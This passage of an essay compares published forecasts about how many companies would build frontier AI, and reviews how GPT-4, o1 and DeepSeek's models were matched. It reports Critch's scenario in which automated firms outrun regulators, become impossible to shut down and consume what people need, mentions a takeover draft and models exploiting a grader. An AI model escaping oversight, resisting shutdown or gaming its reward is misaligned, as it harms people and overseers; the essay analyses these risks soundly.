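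The calculation depends on an assumption that few believers in fast takeoff would accept. Byrnes objected that his view made no prediction about the earnings of language models, since he didn't regard them as early versions of human-level AI. He compared Christiano's method to using the law of conservation of energy to calculate the half-life of tritium. He also thought it had always been obvious that ordinary AI could earn a billion dollars, as the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year. Christiano answered that if such systems transform the world first, takeoff has been slow whatever comes later. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore believe that the impact of these systems will stop short of that, and should say at what point.

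Asked in 2021 what he might see in ten years if the world still existed, Yudkowsky mentioned AI companions as a possible hundred-billion-dollar industry. The present total therefore doesn't count much against his view, although he had also expected regulation to block most of the profits from AI. A stronger test is still to come, because $100 billion is at most 1 percent of what the slow view predicts.

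Christiano's revenue forecast for Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, was far too low. He suggested that it might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Five doublings from $10 million would make $320 million a year, and Anthropic, which sells largely to businesses and programmers, earns about 200 times that. Yudkowsky had said he might bet on "literally anything else but that" curve, and he would have won that bet.

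The division of revenue is a better indicator of the number of developers than the total, because a single company earning $100 billion would support the slow view just as well as two companies sharing that amount. Yudkowsky pointed out that competition can also keep earnings well below the value a product creates, so this test understates AI's importance in a crowded market.

### Drexler: services instead of an agent

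Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned whether superintelligence would be a single agent. He started from existing practice, in which researchers build systems for particular tasks and use some of them to speed up further research. One tool might search for better network designs while another prepares data and a third writes code. As the tools improve, they take over more of the research, and progress can accelerate without any program rewriting itself. The improvement that Good attributed to one machine would come from the whole research process.

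Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. A service uses limited resources to do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a component, and then stops. The services become comprehensive when they can also develop new services. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, but no single system would need long-term goals of its own. Drexler argued that people could get most of what they wanted without such agents. He didn't rule out that someone would build one, but he argued that a world with powerful services would be better able to defend itself against it.

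Drexler was right to expect several developers, but general models came to dominate instead of specialised services. He knew that even a translation system might need broad knowledge of the world, so a general model's broad knowledge alone doesn't contradict him. But he expected generality to come from the collection of services, and customers now get much of it from a single model.

His description fits how models are sold and used better than it fits the models themselves. Companies charge for each use of a model, and many smaller firms build specialised products around models they could not have trained themselves. People also still direct AI research and delegate parts of it to models. However, the frontier companies increasingly sell agents that work for hours with little supervision, a move towards the kind of system Drexler thought unnecessary.

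Drexler was roughly right about the number of developers, but he expected a market of specialised services, and the industry built general models instead. A market like his, or like Hanson's economy of specialised AIs, would have had room for far more leading companies than general models have left.

### Kokotajlo's story, year by year

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) presents Kokotajlo's best guess about the future in a form that reads like fiction. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote one of 2023 assuming the first was true, and continued this way to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, and challenged anyone who criticized it in hindsight to produce a more accurate story of similar detail that they had written in 2021.

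In Kokotajlo's forecast for 2022, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have huge models trained on images as well as text, and none is far ahead. Google already owned DeepMind, so the four laboratories belonged to three companies, two of which have since topped Epoch's index. He left out Anthropic, then a new company, and named no Chinese developer.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the largest models of 2023 cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and use a significant fraction of Nvidia's output. Sales recover the cost within about a year, and investors put large sums into start-ups that build applications on top of the models. Collier (2026) notes in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, that OpenAI's actual annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by the end of 2023. High costs and quick revenue explain much about the field that followed,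 because the costs kept most organisations out and the revenue gave more than one company a reason to pay them.

The story's 2024 is less accurate. Companies stop training substantially bigger models and refine the ones they have. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs, but these hardly slow progress, partly because AI now helps to design chips and makes it easier for others to enter the business. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the real export limits came in late 2022. The blog's writer, Alexander, worked with Kokotajlo on the later scenario *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. In reality, developers trained bigger models in 2024, and the chip shortage continued because new factories were late. Kokotajlo agrees that he overestimated how fast the industry could build them.

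By 2025 in the story, developers have shifted their focus from making models bigger to letting them think longer. They connect several models into what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", now better known as agent frameworks. A model that would have cost $1 billion to train in 2020 costs $10 million, because training takes a tenth of the computation and each unit of computation costs a tenth as much. This drop in cost should help fast followers, but Kokotajlo didn't explore how it would affect competition.

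In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026, AI assistants finally work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots. (Kokotajlo told Collier that the real number was already in the billions.) The internet has split into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. The chatbots in the last three are "generally less advanced". Training a model costs so much that small businesses use Google's models and accept the politics that come with them, while a religious coalition that builds its own falls years behind.

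In the story, as in reality, China trails the leading American companies, although the story doesn't specify by how much. The split into territories didn't happen, as Kokotajlo concedes. A Chinese developer told Collier that the Communist Party's influence on his country's models was a crude outer layer, and that underneath they resembled everyone else's because they had learned from similar data. The story also has no open-weight developers, so it misses how Chinese models spread abroad and gives small businesses less choice than they really have.

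Kokotajlo told Collier that reality had stayed closer to the story than he expected, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. The number of developers was among his safer guesses, and his forecasts about revenue and agents were bolder. Large companies were already building language models in 2021, so he only had to assume that they would continue and that none would get far ahead of the others.

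Kokotajlo's agreement with Christiano also ends with the last published year, 2026. He later explained that he had stopped there because AI took over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. Some readers who expected decades of ordinary progress had found the story plausible without noticing that it was leading to an AI takeover. He described competition among companies up to takeoff, but still thought, as he had argued earlier, that someone might win once takeoff began.

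### Critch: a disaster with no leader

Christiano and Drexler both gave reasons to fear a field of many developers less than a single superintelligence, but Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, described how such a field could be fatal.

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish a method that combines language skills with planning. Competing companies use it to build management software good enough to run a firm's staff directly. Businesses that automate more of their decisions beat those that automate fewer, and the software gradually replaces managers all the way up to the chief executive. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and manufacturing, and form what Critch called a production web. They move too fast for regulators or shareholders to follow. Goods are plentiful, so for a long time people can't tell whether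 the companies are serving them or just keeping them quiet. By the time the answer is clear, the companies are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. They then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

No company in this story has a decisive strategic advantage, and the outcome doesn't depend on one. If one firm slowed down for safety, others would take its customers. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it leads to much the same result whichever agents take part. No company in the production web is ever far enough ahead to be careful, as a strong leader could be in the 2013 race model.

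Christiano doubted that competition was the root of the problem. He argued that if each company's AI did what its owners wanted, the owners would not let it destroy the things they need to live, so the story is mainly about AI systems that fail to serve anyone. Critch thought that making each system obey its owner would not be enough, since every owner could still face pressure to hand over more control and no one would be responsible for the combined result. They could both be right about different versions of the story. They disagreed about how much owners could still see and change once all their competitors had automated.

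The AI industry in 2026 resembles the story's opening, with several suppliers selling similar software to businesses everywhere. The later stages require AI that can run companies. Epoch tested the leading models on its own work, and the results suggest that such AI is still some way off. The story depends less on how many companies build AI than on how many use it. A monopolist could start the same process by selling its management software to every firm in the world.

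### The five questions

Critch was describing a danger, so the table compares his story with the field as an illustration and gives no verdict on it as a forecast. The verdicts on the other three cover only the years before takeoff, except where noted.

| Question | Christiano | Drexler | Kokotajlo (2021) | Critch's story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many developers? | Many: borne out | Many: borne out, though fewer than a market of specialists would have | Several at the frontier: borne out | Many: good match |
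| What kind? | Companies with huge investment: borne out | Makers of specialised services: contradicted at the frontier | Large technology companies: mostly borne out | Competing companies: good match |
| How large a lead? | Small, because similar systems come first: borne out | Not stated: no verdict | Small among the leaders, with China behind: borne out | None large enough to allow a pause: can't be judged yet |
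| Hidden or sold? | Sold: borne out. Trillions in revenue before takeoff: not yet testable | Sold as services: borne out | Sold as chatbots and assistants: borne out | Sold to every industry: good match |
| Who follows, and how? | Rivals who see the profits and invest: borne out | Many developers sharing the work: partly borne out | China, with less advanced models: borne out. Separate national and political systems: contradicted | Companies using a published method: partial match |

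Christiano got the most forecasts right, and his main reason, that profits would attract rivals at every step, also best explains the field. He was wrong about Nvidia, expecting too much competition in chips, and about Codex, expecting too little growth in AI sales. Both errors would matter in a takeoff, when a company with fast-growing revenue and first claim on scarce chips might pull away from the others.

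## The government project: Situational Awareness (2024) and AI 2027 (2025)

Christiano and Critch described companies building AI for profit and gave governments a small part. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the American government would never leave something so powerful to start-ups. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay released on 4 June 2024, he forecast that Washington would be running AI development by 2027 or 2028, as it had once run the atomic bomb project. Critics such as Kannegieter (2024) thought the essay's assumptions needed more scrutiny. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-writers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one American company stays ahead while the government works more and more closely with it.

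### The Manhattan Project as a model

Nuclear fission was a laboratory subject in 1939, and by 1945 the Manhattan Project had turned it into a weapon that destroyed two cities. People who expect AI to be a decisive weapon have an obvious reason to use the project as a model. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in 2015. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the idea circulated in Silicon Valley for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it to a wider public.

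Taken literally, a Manhattan Project is a single, secret national effort run by a state, with no market for its product. Most people who invoke it mean something looser. In *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, notes that phrases such as "a new Manhattan Project" were rare in American books during the Cold War and spread only after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013 somebody was calling for one almost every week, for anything from cancer research to nutritional supplements. Wellerstein objected that the original was much more than a big government investment.

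The Manhattan Project was highly secret. President Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds because his adviser Vannevar Bush warned that defending a budget request before Congress would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The cost rose from Bush's guess of $400 million to $2 billion with little outside scrutiny. Most of the workers didn't know the project's purpose, and fewer than a dozen people considered how to use the bomb. Their original aim was to deter Germany, which never had a serious bomb programme, but the United States used the bomb on Japan.

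The Manhattan Project's secrecy didn't keep out Soviet spies. Germany and Japan learned little, but Wellerstein attributes this largely to their weak spying in the United States, where they missed several prominent leaks. After the war, American officials wrongly assumed that there was a single atomic secret and that their monopoly would last. AI depends even less on a single secret. Engineers at competing companies in the United States and China already know how to build near-frontier models, so a government that classified the subject now would be starting very late.

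A government project would also have to take over a working industry. In 1942 there was no market for atomic bombs, so the Army had no owners or customers to displace. The frontier AI companies have both, and a state that stopped them from selling their products would lose the revenue that pays for much of their research.

The bomb also changed military power abruptly. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that the case for racing to superintelligence requires AI to change it just as abruptly. If AI's military value grows gradually, other states can start their own projects and keep up. AI has improved in small steps since 2023, which weakens the comparison with the bomb for now, though a fast takeoff could restore it.

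The comparison works better for costs. The Manhattan Project spent about 80 percent of its money on the factories at Hanford and Oak Ridge that made the bomb's nuclear fuel, and 4 percent on the laboratory at Los Alamos. Frontier AI also needs enormous industrial sites as well as researchers, but private investors can now pay for the sites. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American output, which would be about $100 billion today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* finds that this roughly equals the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI and its partners. The government therefore has less reason to build such sites itself than it had in 1942.

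### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Aschenbrenner called the future government effort "The Project". He said his main claim was a prediction, though he also argued that the government should step in. Aschenbrenner (2024) said he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial interest in some of his forecasts.

He set out the sequence in the essay's chapter *IV. The Project*. Around 2025 or 2026, AI earns big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and outperforms people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. At some point a frightening demonstration, perhaps a model that hacks critical systems by itself or helps novices make biological weapons, convinces officials in Washington that the danger is real. In 2026 or 2027, officials start to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. Between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred researchers move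 to a secure site, and the government's partners build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. AI takes over AI research in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

He didn't think the military would necessarily employ the researchers. The government might contract with the laboratories, as it does with Boeing and Lockheed Martin for defence, or form a joint venture with them and the big cloud-computing companies. Either way, he expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to provide trillions of dollars. He also expected allies to join, including Britain, where DeepMind is based, and Japan and South Korea, which help make chips. After the emergency, companies would go back to selling civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology to build the 707 airliner.

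Aschenbrenner expected the government to act late and clumsily, as it had with the atomic bomb and Covid. Officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his early work on uranium, and in 1941 an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. In March 2020 many American officials were still dismissing Covid, yet within weeks Congress was spending more than a tenth of the country's annual output on it. Because he expected a late start, the lack of a government project in 2025 is not evidence against his forecast.

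He expected a government takeover mainly because he thought no private company could protect its models from theft by Chinese intelligence at full effort, and that Congress would intervene once it learned the extent of the spying. He also thought officials would not let a chief executive command what amounted to the world's most powerful weapon.

The last reason concerns the length of the lead. Situational Awareness argues in its chapter on China that a two-year lead would leave time for safety work, while a two-month lead would leave none. This resembles the 2013 race model, in which a larger gap lets the leader be more careful. Merging the American laboratories would remove the closest competitors and leave China as the main rival. Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by stealing American methods and outbuilding the United States. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much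 electricity capacity as the United States had in total.

Katzke and Futerman object that such a project would provoke the war it was supposed to win. If Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence would cancel their nuclear deterrent, they would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before it was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China still thought it could win. But Aschenbrenner himself expected China to understand the stakes, and Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy probably impossible at the necessary scale. China would still think it could win only if the race were close, which the project was meant to prevent. Their conclusion assumes that both governments are rational and well informed, which they take from the argument for racing without defending it.

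### One leader and its pursuers in AI 2027

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, knowing that a detailed path is less likely to come true than a vague one.

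The leading American company in the story is called OpenBrain, so as not to single out a real one. Its American rivals have no names. The leading Chinese company is DeepCent. The story gives these leads and steps:

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's lead | Part played by the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 3 to 9 months over other companies | Receives assurances about safety |
| Mid-2026 | About 6 months over DeepCent | No new step |
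| Late 2026 | Rivals seem to be catching up until OpenBrain releases a much cheaper model | The Defense Department expands its contracts with OpenBrain |
| February 2027 | China steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model | Considers nationalisation, declines, then sends military and intelligence staff to guard the company |
| July 2027 | About 6 months over American rivals | Refuses the rivals' pleas to slow OpenBrain |
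| August 2027 | 2 months over DeepCent | Plans to seize the rivals' data centres for OpenBrain if necessary |
| October 2027 | Still 2 months over DeepCent | Joins the company's managers on an oversight committee |

(The July lead is an inference: the rivals' new models approach what OpenBrain had in January.)

OpenBrain stays ahead by using its models to speed up its research. By early 2026 it is improving its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. It releases its models at first, but from January 2027 it keeps the best ones for itself and a few dozen officials. The president's advisers, who come from the technology industry, tell him that nationalising the company would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Astral Codex Ten describes the eventual arrangement as similar to a defence contract, which is close to what Aschenbrenner expected. But in his forecast the laboratories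 merge, while in *AI 2027* one company wins the government's backing and the others fall behind.

In AI 2027, China consolidates its AI research faster than the United States does. In mid-2026 its leader begins to nationalise AI research and orders companies to share information. Over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, with a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, so even a united effort can't keep up without stealing OpenBrain's model.

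Between mid-2026 and August 2027, DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain falls from six months to two, but the gap in research progress grows. At OpenBrain's early-2026 speed, a six-month lead equals nine months of ordinary progress in algorithms. OpenBrain works at ten times the ordinary speed by June 2027 and 25 times by August, so the last two months before August equal between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo had made the same distinction between a lead in time and a lead in research progress when he corrected his 2019 argument.

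### What has come due

AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and conceded that the race was closer than it had predicted. The top American companies were zero to two months apart, instead of three to nine. A reader replied that it no longer made sense to say any company was in the lead, since each was ahead at different things, and that the project hadn't said whose lead it was measuring.

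The concession is fair for the closest rivals but slightly too generous to the critics. OpenAI's lead with GPT-5 in 2025 falls within the original range, as do the gaps to xAI and Meta in September 2026. The prediction's main error was not allowing for a second and third company close behind the first.

AI 2027 made the same mistake about revenue. It was roughly right about how much a leading AI company could earn, but two companies were earning that much. In the scenario, the leading company's annualized revenue reaches $55 billion in 2026. Anthropic passed that figure by the end of July, and OpenAI was earning on a similar scale.

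AI 2027's forecast of a six-month lag for China in mid-2026 was good, as the measured lag that July was between four and seven months. It is too early to judge its forecast that Chinese labs would share information and then merge. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were still releasing rival models under their own names in July and August 2026, but they could have been secretly ordered to share information, and the full merger isn't due until mid-2027.

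In AI 2027, the Defense Department starts to rely on OpenBrain directly in late 2026. The real department moved sooner, announcing contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Buying from all four helps to keep them in business.

Most of the remaining predictions in *AI 2027* concern 2027, and its writers expect them to come true late. Progress on the quantities they could measure was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Counting from the scenario's publication, that would move the theft of Agent-2 from February 2027 to early 2028 and the oversight committee to early 2029. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave mid-2028 as his median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers. But later dates also delay the point at which the predictions can be shown to be wrong.

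Aschenbrenner's early predictions have a mixed record. In a footnote about why open-source AI would matter less as costs rose, he predicted that there would be two or three leading developers and that open models would be a couple of years behind. Three companies have led since 2023, but the measured lag for open models is four to six months. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged AI revenue in spring 2026 to be well short of the $100 billion he had predicted, but OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that annual rate by August.

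The scorecard finds growing involvement by national-security officials but no government takeover through the Project, and notes that the deadline for one hasn't passed. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by 21 May 2026 no laboratories had merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars and no alliance of democracies had formed. The government had also loosened its controls on chip exports, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted.

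### Four steps in Washington

American officials have used the language of a national AI project several times since 2024, but none of their steps has yet changed who builds frontier models.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman judged a month later that this thinking had not yet much influenced American policy, and Congress has not set up such a programme since.

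The Energy Department came closer to starting one. Its head, Chris Wright, explicitly compared AI to the wartime Manhattan Project, The National Interest (2025) reported. The department also called for a "new Manhattan Project" on social media, and Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* objected. In November 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which also invokes the Manhattan Project. Under the order, the department must combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The government may train useful scientific models this way. But the mission is meant to speed up discoveries in fields such as energy and materials, and no national laboratory has produced a rival to the companies' general models.

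On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Aschenbrenner had cited the companies' voluntary promises to the White House in 2023 as a precedent for a voluntary merger. The companies made further promises in the 2026 accord but remain separate.

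Five days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy fits Aschenbrenner's forecast better than anything before it. The force may eventually run a national project, but it has not taken over any laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI released new commercial models the following month.

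### Looking for a secret programme

Public rankings can't show what a secret programme has built. Officials hid the Manhattan Project's huge budget from nearly all of Congress, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no secret AI project exists. However, a frontier AI project would need chips, electricity and researchers in quantities that are hard to conceal.

Few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, and many companies are waiting for these chips. If a government bought a large share, other customers would probably notice longer delays or missing deliveries. Chip companies' accounts might also show large sales that didn't match any known data centre.

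Power use would be harder to hide. *AI 2027*, which calls major data centres "hard to miss", gives OpenBrain a peak demand of 6 gigawatts in 2026, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. A site of that size needs new power lines, substations and cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph. The Army built whole secret cities for the atomic bomb, as CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes, but that was before satellites.

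People can notice when researchers move to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. A halt in publishing would be a weaker clue now, because the leading companies already publish little about their best models. But if several hundred well-known researchers left OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for an undisclosed employer, their colleagues would talk.

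These traces would reveal a separate government project much more reliably than a secret contract with an existing company. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. They may be wrong if a company trains a classified model in the same data centre that serves its customers, using the same chips and staff. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public in much this way. A programme could also start from a finished model, copied or supplied by its maker, and so need far less computing power than the company that trained it.

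The lack of visible traces is therefore fairly good evidence against a separate government project on the scale of the leading companies, but only weak evidence against an undisclosed arrangement with one of them.

### The five questions

| Question | Aschenbrenner | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| How many developers? | Two or three leaders at first: borne out. One merged American project by 2028: not yet testable | One clear leader with several pursuers: contradicted. One Chinese effort by mid-2027: not yet testable |
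| What kind? | Companies, then a state-led partnership: first part borne out, second not yet testable | A private company under growing state control: private company borne out, state control not yet testable |
| How large a lead? | Western laboratories well ahead of China unless it steals their methods: no verdict | 3 to 9 months over American rivals: contradicted for the closest. About 6 months over China in mid-2026: borne out |
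| Hidden or sold? | Military uses reserved for the state, civilian products later: not yet testable | Sold until the end of 2026: borne out so far. Best models withheld from 2027: not yet testable |
| Who follows, and how? | China, by building and stealing: no verdict. Open models a couple of years behind: contradicted | American rivals with their own data centres: borne out. China, by stealing a model in 2027: not yet testable |

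Aschenbrenner's central forecast will be wrong if there is no government project by the end of 2028. *AI 2027* will be harder to judge by its dates, because the officials in its scenario react to what the models can do, so slower AI progress would also delay their response.

The existence of many competing companies is weaker evidence against a government project than against Yudkowsky's small team or Tegmark's Omegas. All three companies that have led since 2023 are American, so the US government could in principle merge them after they had done most of the work. If China also merged its developers, a field of ten companies could shrink to two national projects within a year or so, without any company having won the race.

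## Three leads and how long they lasted: GPT-4, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* expected China to catch up with the United States partly by theft. Three American models have had a substantial lead of some kind since 2023, and there is no public evidence that anyone ended those leads by stealing a model's weights. OpenAI was selling GPT-4 and o1 while its rivals worked to match them. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the general market, but OpenAI still matched the model's best-known test result within weeks.

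### GPT-4 and the price of matching it

GPT-4 was expensive by the standards of March 2023. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, puts GPT-4's training cost at $50 million to $100 million. The upper figure is about three-quarters of all the donations OpenAI had raised as a non-profit. But several companies could afford that much. Anthropic, some of whose founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, passed GPT-4 on Epoch's index about a year later with Claude 3 Opus.

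Meta spent on a similar scale. In July 2024 it published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which scored well above GPT-4. Meta trained it for 30.84 million processor-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). At $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million.

Training costs then fell sharply. In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which it described as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both stronger than the original GPT-4. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training time of 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, an eleventh of the time Meta needed, even though H800s are weaker than H100s. So 21 months after GPT-4 came out, a company could surpass it with a training run that cost roughly a tenth as much as Meta's.

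### The Google memo and the leaked weights

At least one insider expected GPT-4 to lose its lead sooner, and to hobbyists. In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a memo inside the company (Fortune, 2023). He argued that Google and OpenAI were both losing to people who built on freely available models. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text a month later as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They added that it was one employee's opinion, and that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it.

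Sernau's main evidence was what had happened to Meta's LLaMA. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and released its code but not its weights, which somebody leaked within about a week. By 12 March a programmer had LLaMA running, very slowly, on a tiny hobby computer called a Raspberry Pi. By 18 March another had it running at a useful speed on a MacBook. Stanford University released Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, on 13 March, and somebody else worked out how to do this training in hours on a single gaming graphics card.

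The method that made this so cheap is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, and ordinary training adjusts every number. With LoRA, the original table *W* stays fixed and the programmer trains only a correction, which is the product of two much thinner tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. If *B* has 8,000 rows and 4 columns, and *A* has 4 rows and 8,000 columns, together they contain 64,000 numbers, a thousand times fewer. People could also share the corrections without sharing Meta's weights.

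University researchers then used LLaMA to build Vicuna for about $300. They trained it partly on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, an early case of distillation. They asked GPT-4 to judge the results and found Vicuna about as good as Google's chatbot Bard, though Sernau himself called this method suspect. Researchers at Berkeley instead asked people to judge Koala, a similar model that cost $100. More than half the time, people either preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference.

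Sernau concluded, "We have no secret sauce". He thought that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, that giant models were slowing Google down, and that Google should publish the weights of some small models. He also thought secrecy was pointless while senior researchers kept leaving for rivals such as OpenAI and taking what they knew with them.

He was right that neither company could keep its methods to itself for long, and that people would be able to adapt and run useful models on cheap machines. But the tests he relied on mostly measured whether people liked a chatbot's answers in ordinary conversation. They gave little evidence about harder work, where the gap between small and large models was much wider.

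His prediction about customers has failed so far. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, although free models trail theirs by only four to six months. He also expected a different kind of free model from the ones that came closest. He wrote that experimenting now took only "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop", and called retraining from scratch "the hard path". DeepSeek trained V3, which has 671 billion parameters, from scratch on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

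Sernau also called Meta the one clear winner, because outsiders were improving its model for free. Two years later Meta had fallen well behind the leader, and it now withholds the weights of its best model. He thought Google should not expect to catch up with open source, but Google led Epoch's index twice in 2025 with closed models.

### o1: what OpenAI showed and what it hid

OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version on 12 September 2024. It was one of the first reasoning models, which write text called a chain of thought as they work through a problem. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying examples to imitate. Two charts show that o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose steadily with more computing during training, and also with more computing while the model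 was answering.

The exam was the AIME, a 15-question math test for strong American high-school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the 2024 questions. o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each, 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 percent when a scoring program chose from 1,000 answers.

OpenAI did not name o1's learning algorithm, describe its training problems or give its size. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary written by the model. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation. A rival could still train on o1's final answers, but not on the reasoning behind them, which would have been more useful.

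But the basic idea was already public. The software developer Willison described o1 in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* as an extension of a trick that users had been exploring for two years. Researchers had found in 2022 that models did better on hard questions if asked to think step by step. The new information in OpenAI's announcement was that reinforcement learning could make this work far better, and that it kept working as the computing increased.

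### How DeepSeek reached similar results

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after o1's debut. It published the weights and described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from the base version of V3 and used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers had published in 2024 as a simpler and cheaper alternative to the usual one. For the first version, R1-Zero, the training went like this:

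1. Give the model a problem with an answer that a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code.
2. Have it write 16 different answers, each with its reasoning.
3. Reward each answer for being correct and for putting the reasoning in the right format.
4. Compare each answer's reward with the rest of its group.
5. Adjust the model so that it produces more answers like the better ones and fewer like the worse ones.

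The comparison in the fourth step gives each answer an advantage *A*, computed from its reward *r*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, while the others earn nothing, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A correct answer counts for more when few answers are correct, and the model learns most from problems that it sometimes solves. Other terms in the full formula keep any one step from changing the model too much.

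DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it how to reason. During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to grade the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such a grader's weaknesses.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent with one attempt, and to 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. The last two scores are above OpenAI's for o1, but only by about half a question on a 15-question exam. Each company also tested its own model, so it is safer to call the two models equal on this exam.

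R1-Zero was awkward to use because it wrote poorly and mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and several more rounds of training, which included a reward for sticking to one language. It distilled R1 into smaller models and gave those away too.

In its December report on V3, DeepSeek described teaching V3 to reason by distilling a model from the R1 series. It therefore had a working reasoning model before R1's release, within about three and a half months of o1's announcement.

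But DeepSeek had matched o1 mainly on mathematics and programming. OpenAI kept the top score on Epoch AI's broader index until Google passed it at the end of March 2025. OpenAI also had a stronger model than those it had released. Epoch AI dates the announcement of o3, o1's successor, to 20 December 2024, a month before R1, but OpenAI did not release the full model until April 2025.

### What $5.6 million paid for

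People often quote $5.6 million as the cost of catching up with OpenAI. DeepSeek calculated that figure in its report on V3 by multiplying 2.788 million processor-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all of it, $5.3 million, was for the main training run, which used 2,048 chips for almost two months.

DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, since it covers only chip rental, and the reinforcement learning that turned V3's base model into R1. Renting the same 2,048 chips for a full year of experiments would cost about $36 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's total spending is unknown, but it was certainly much more than $5.6 million.

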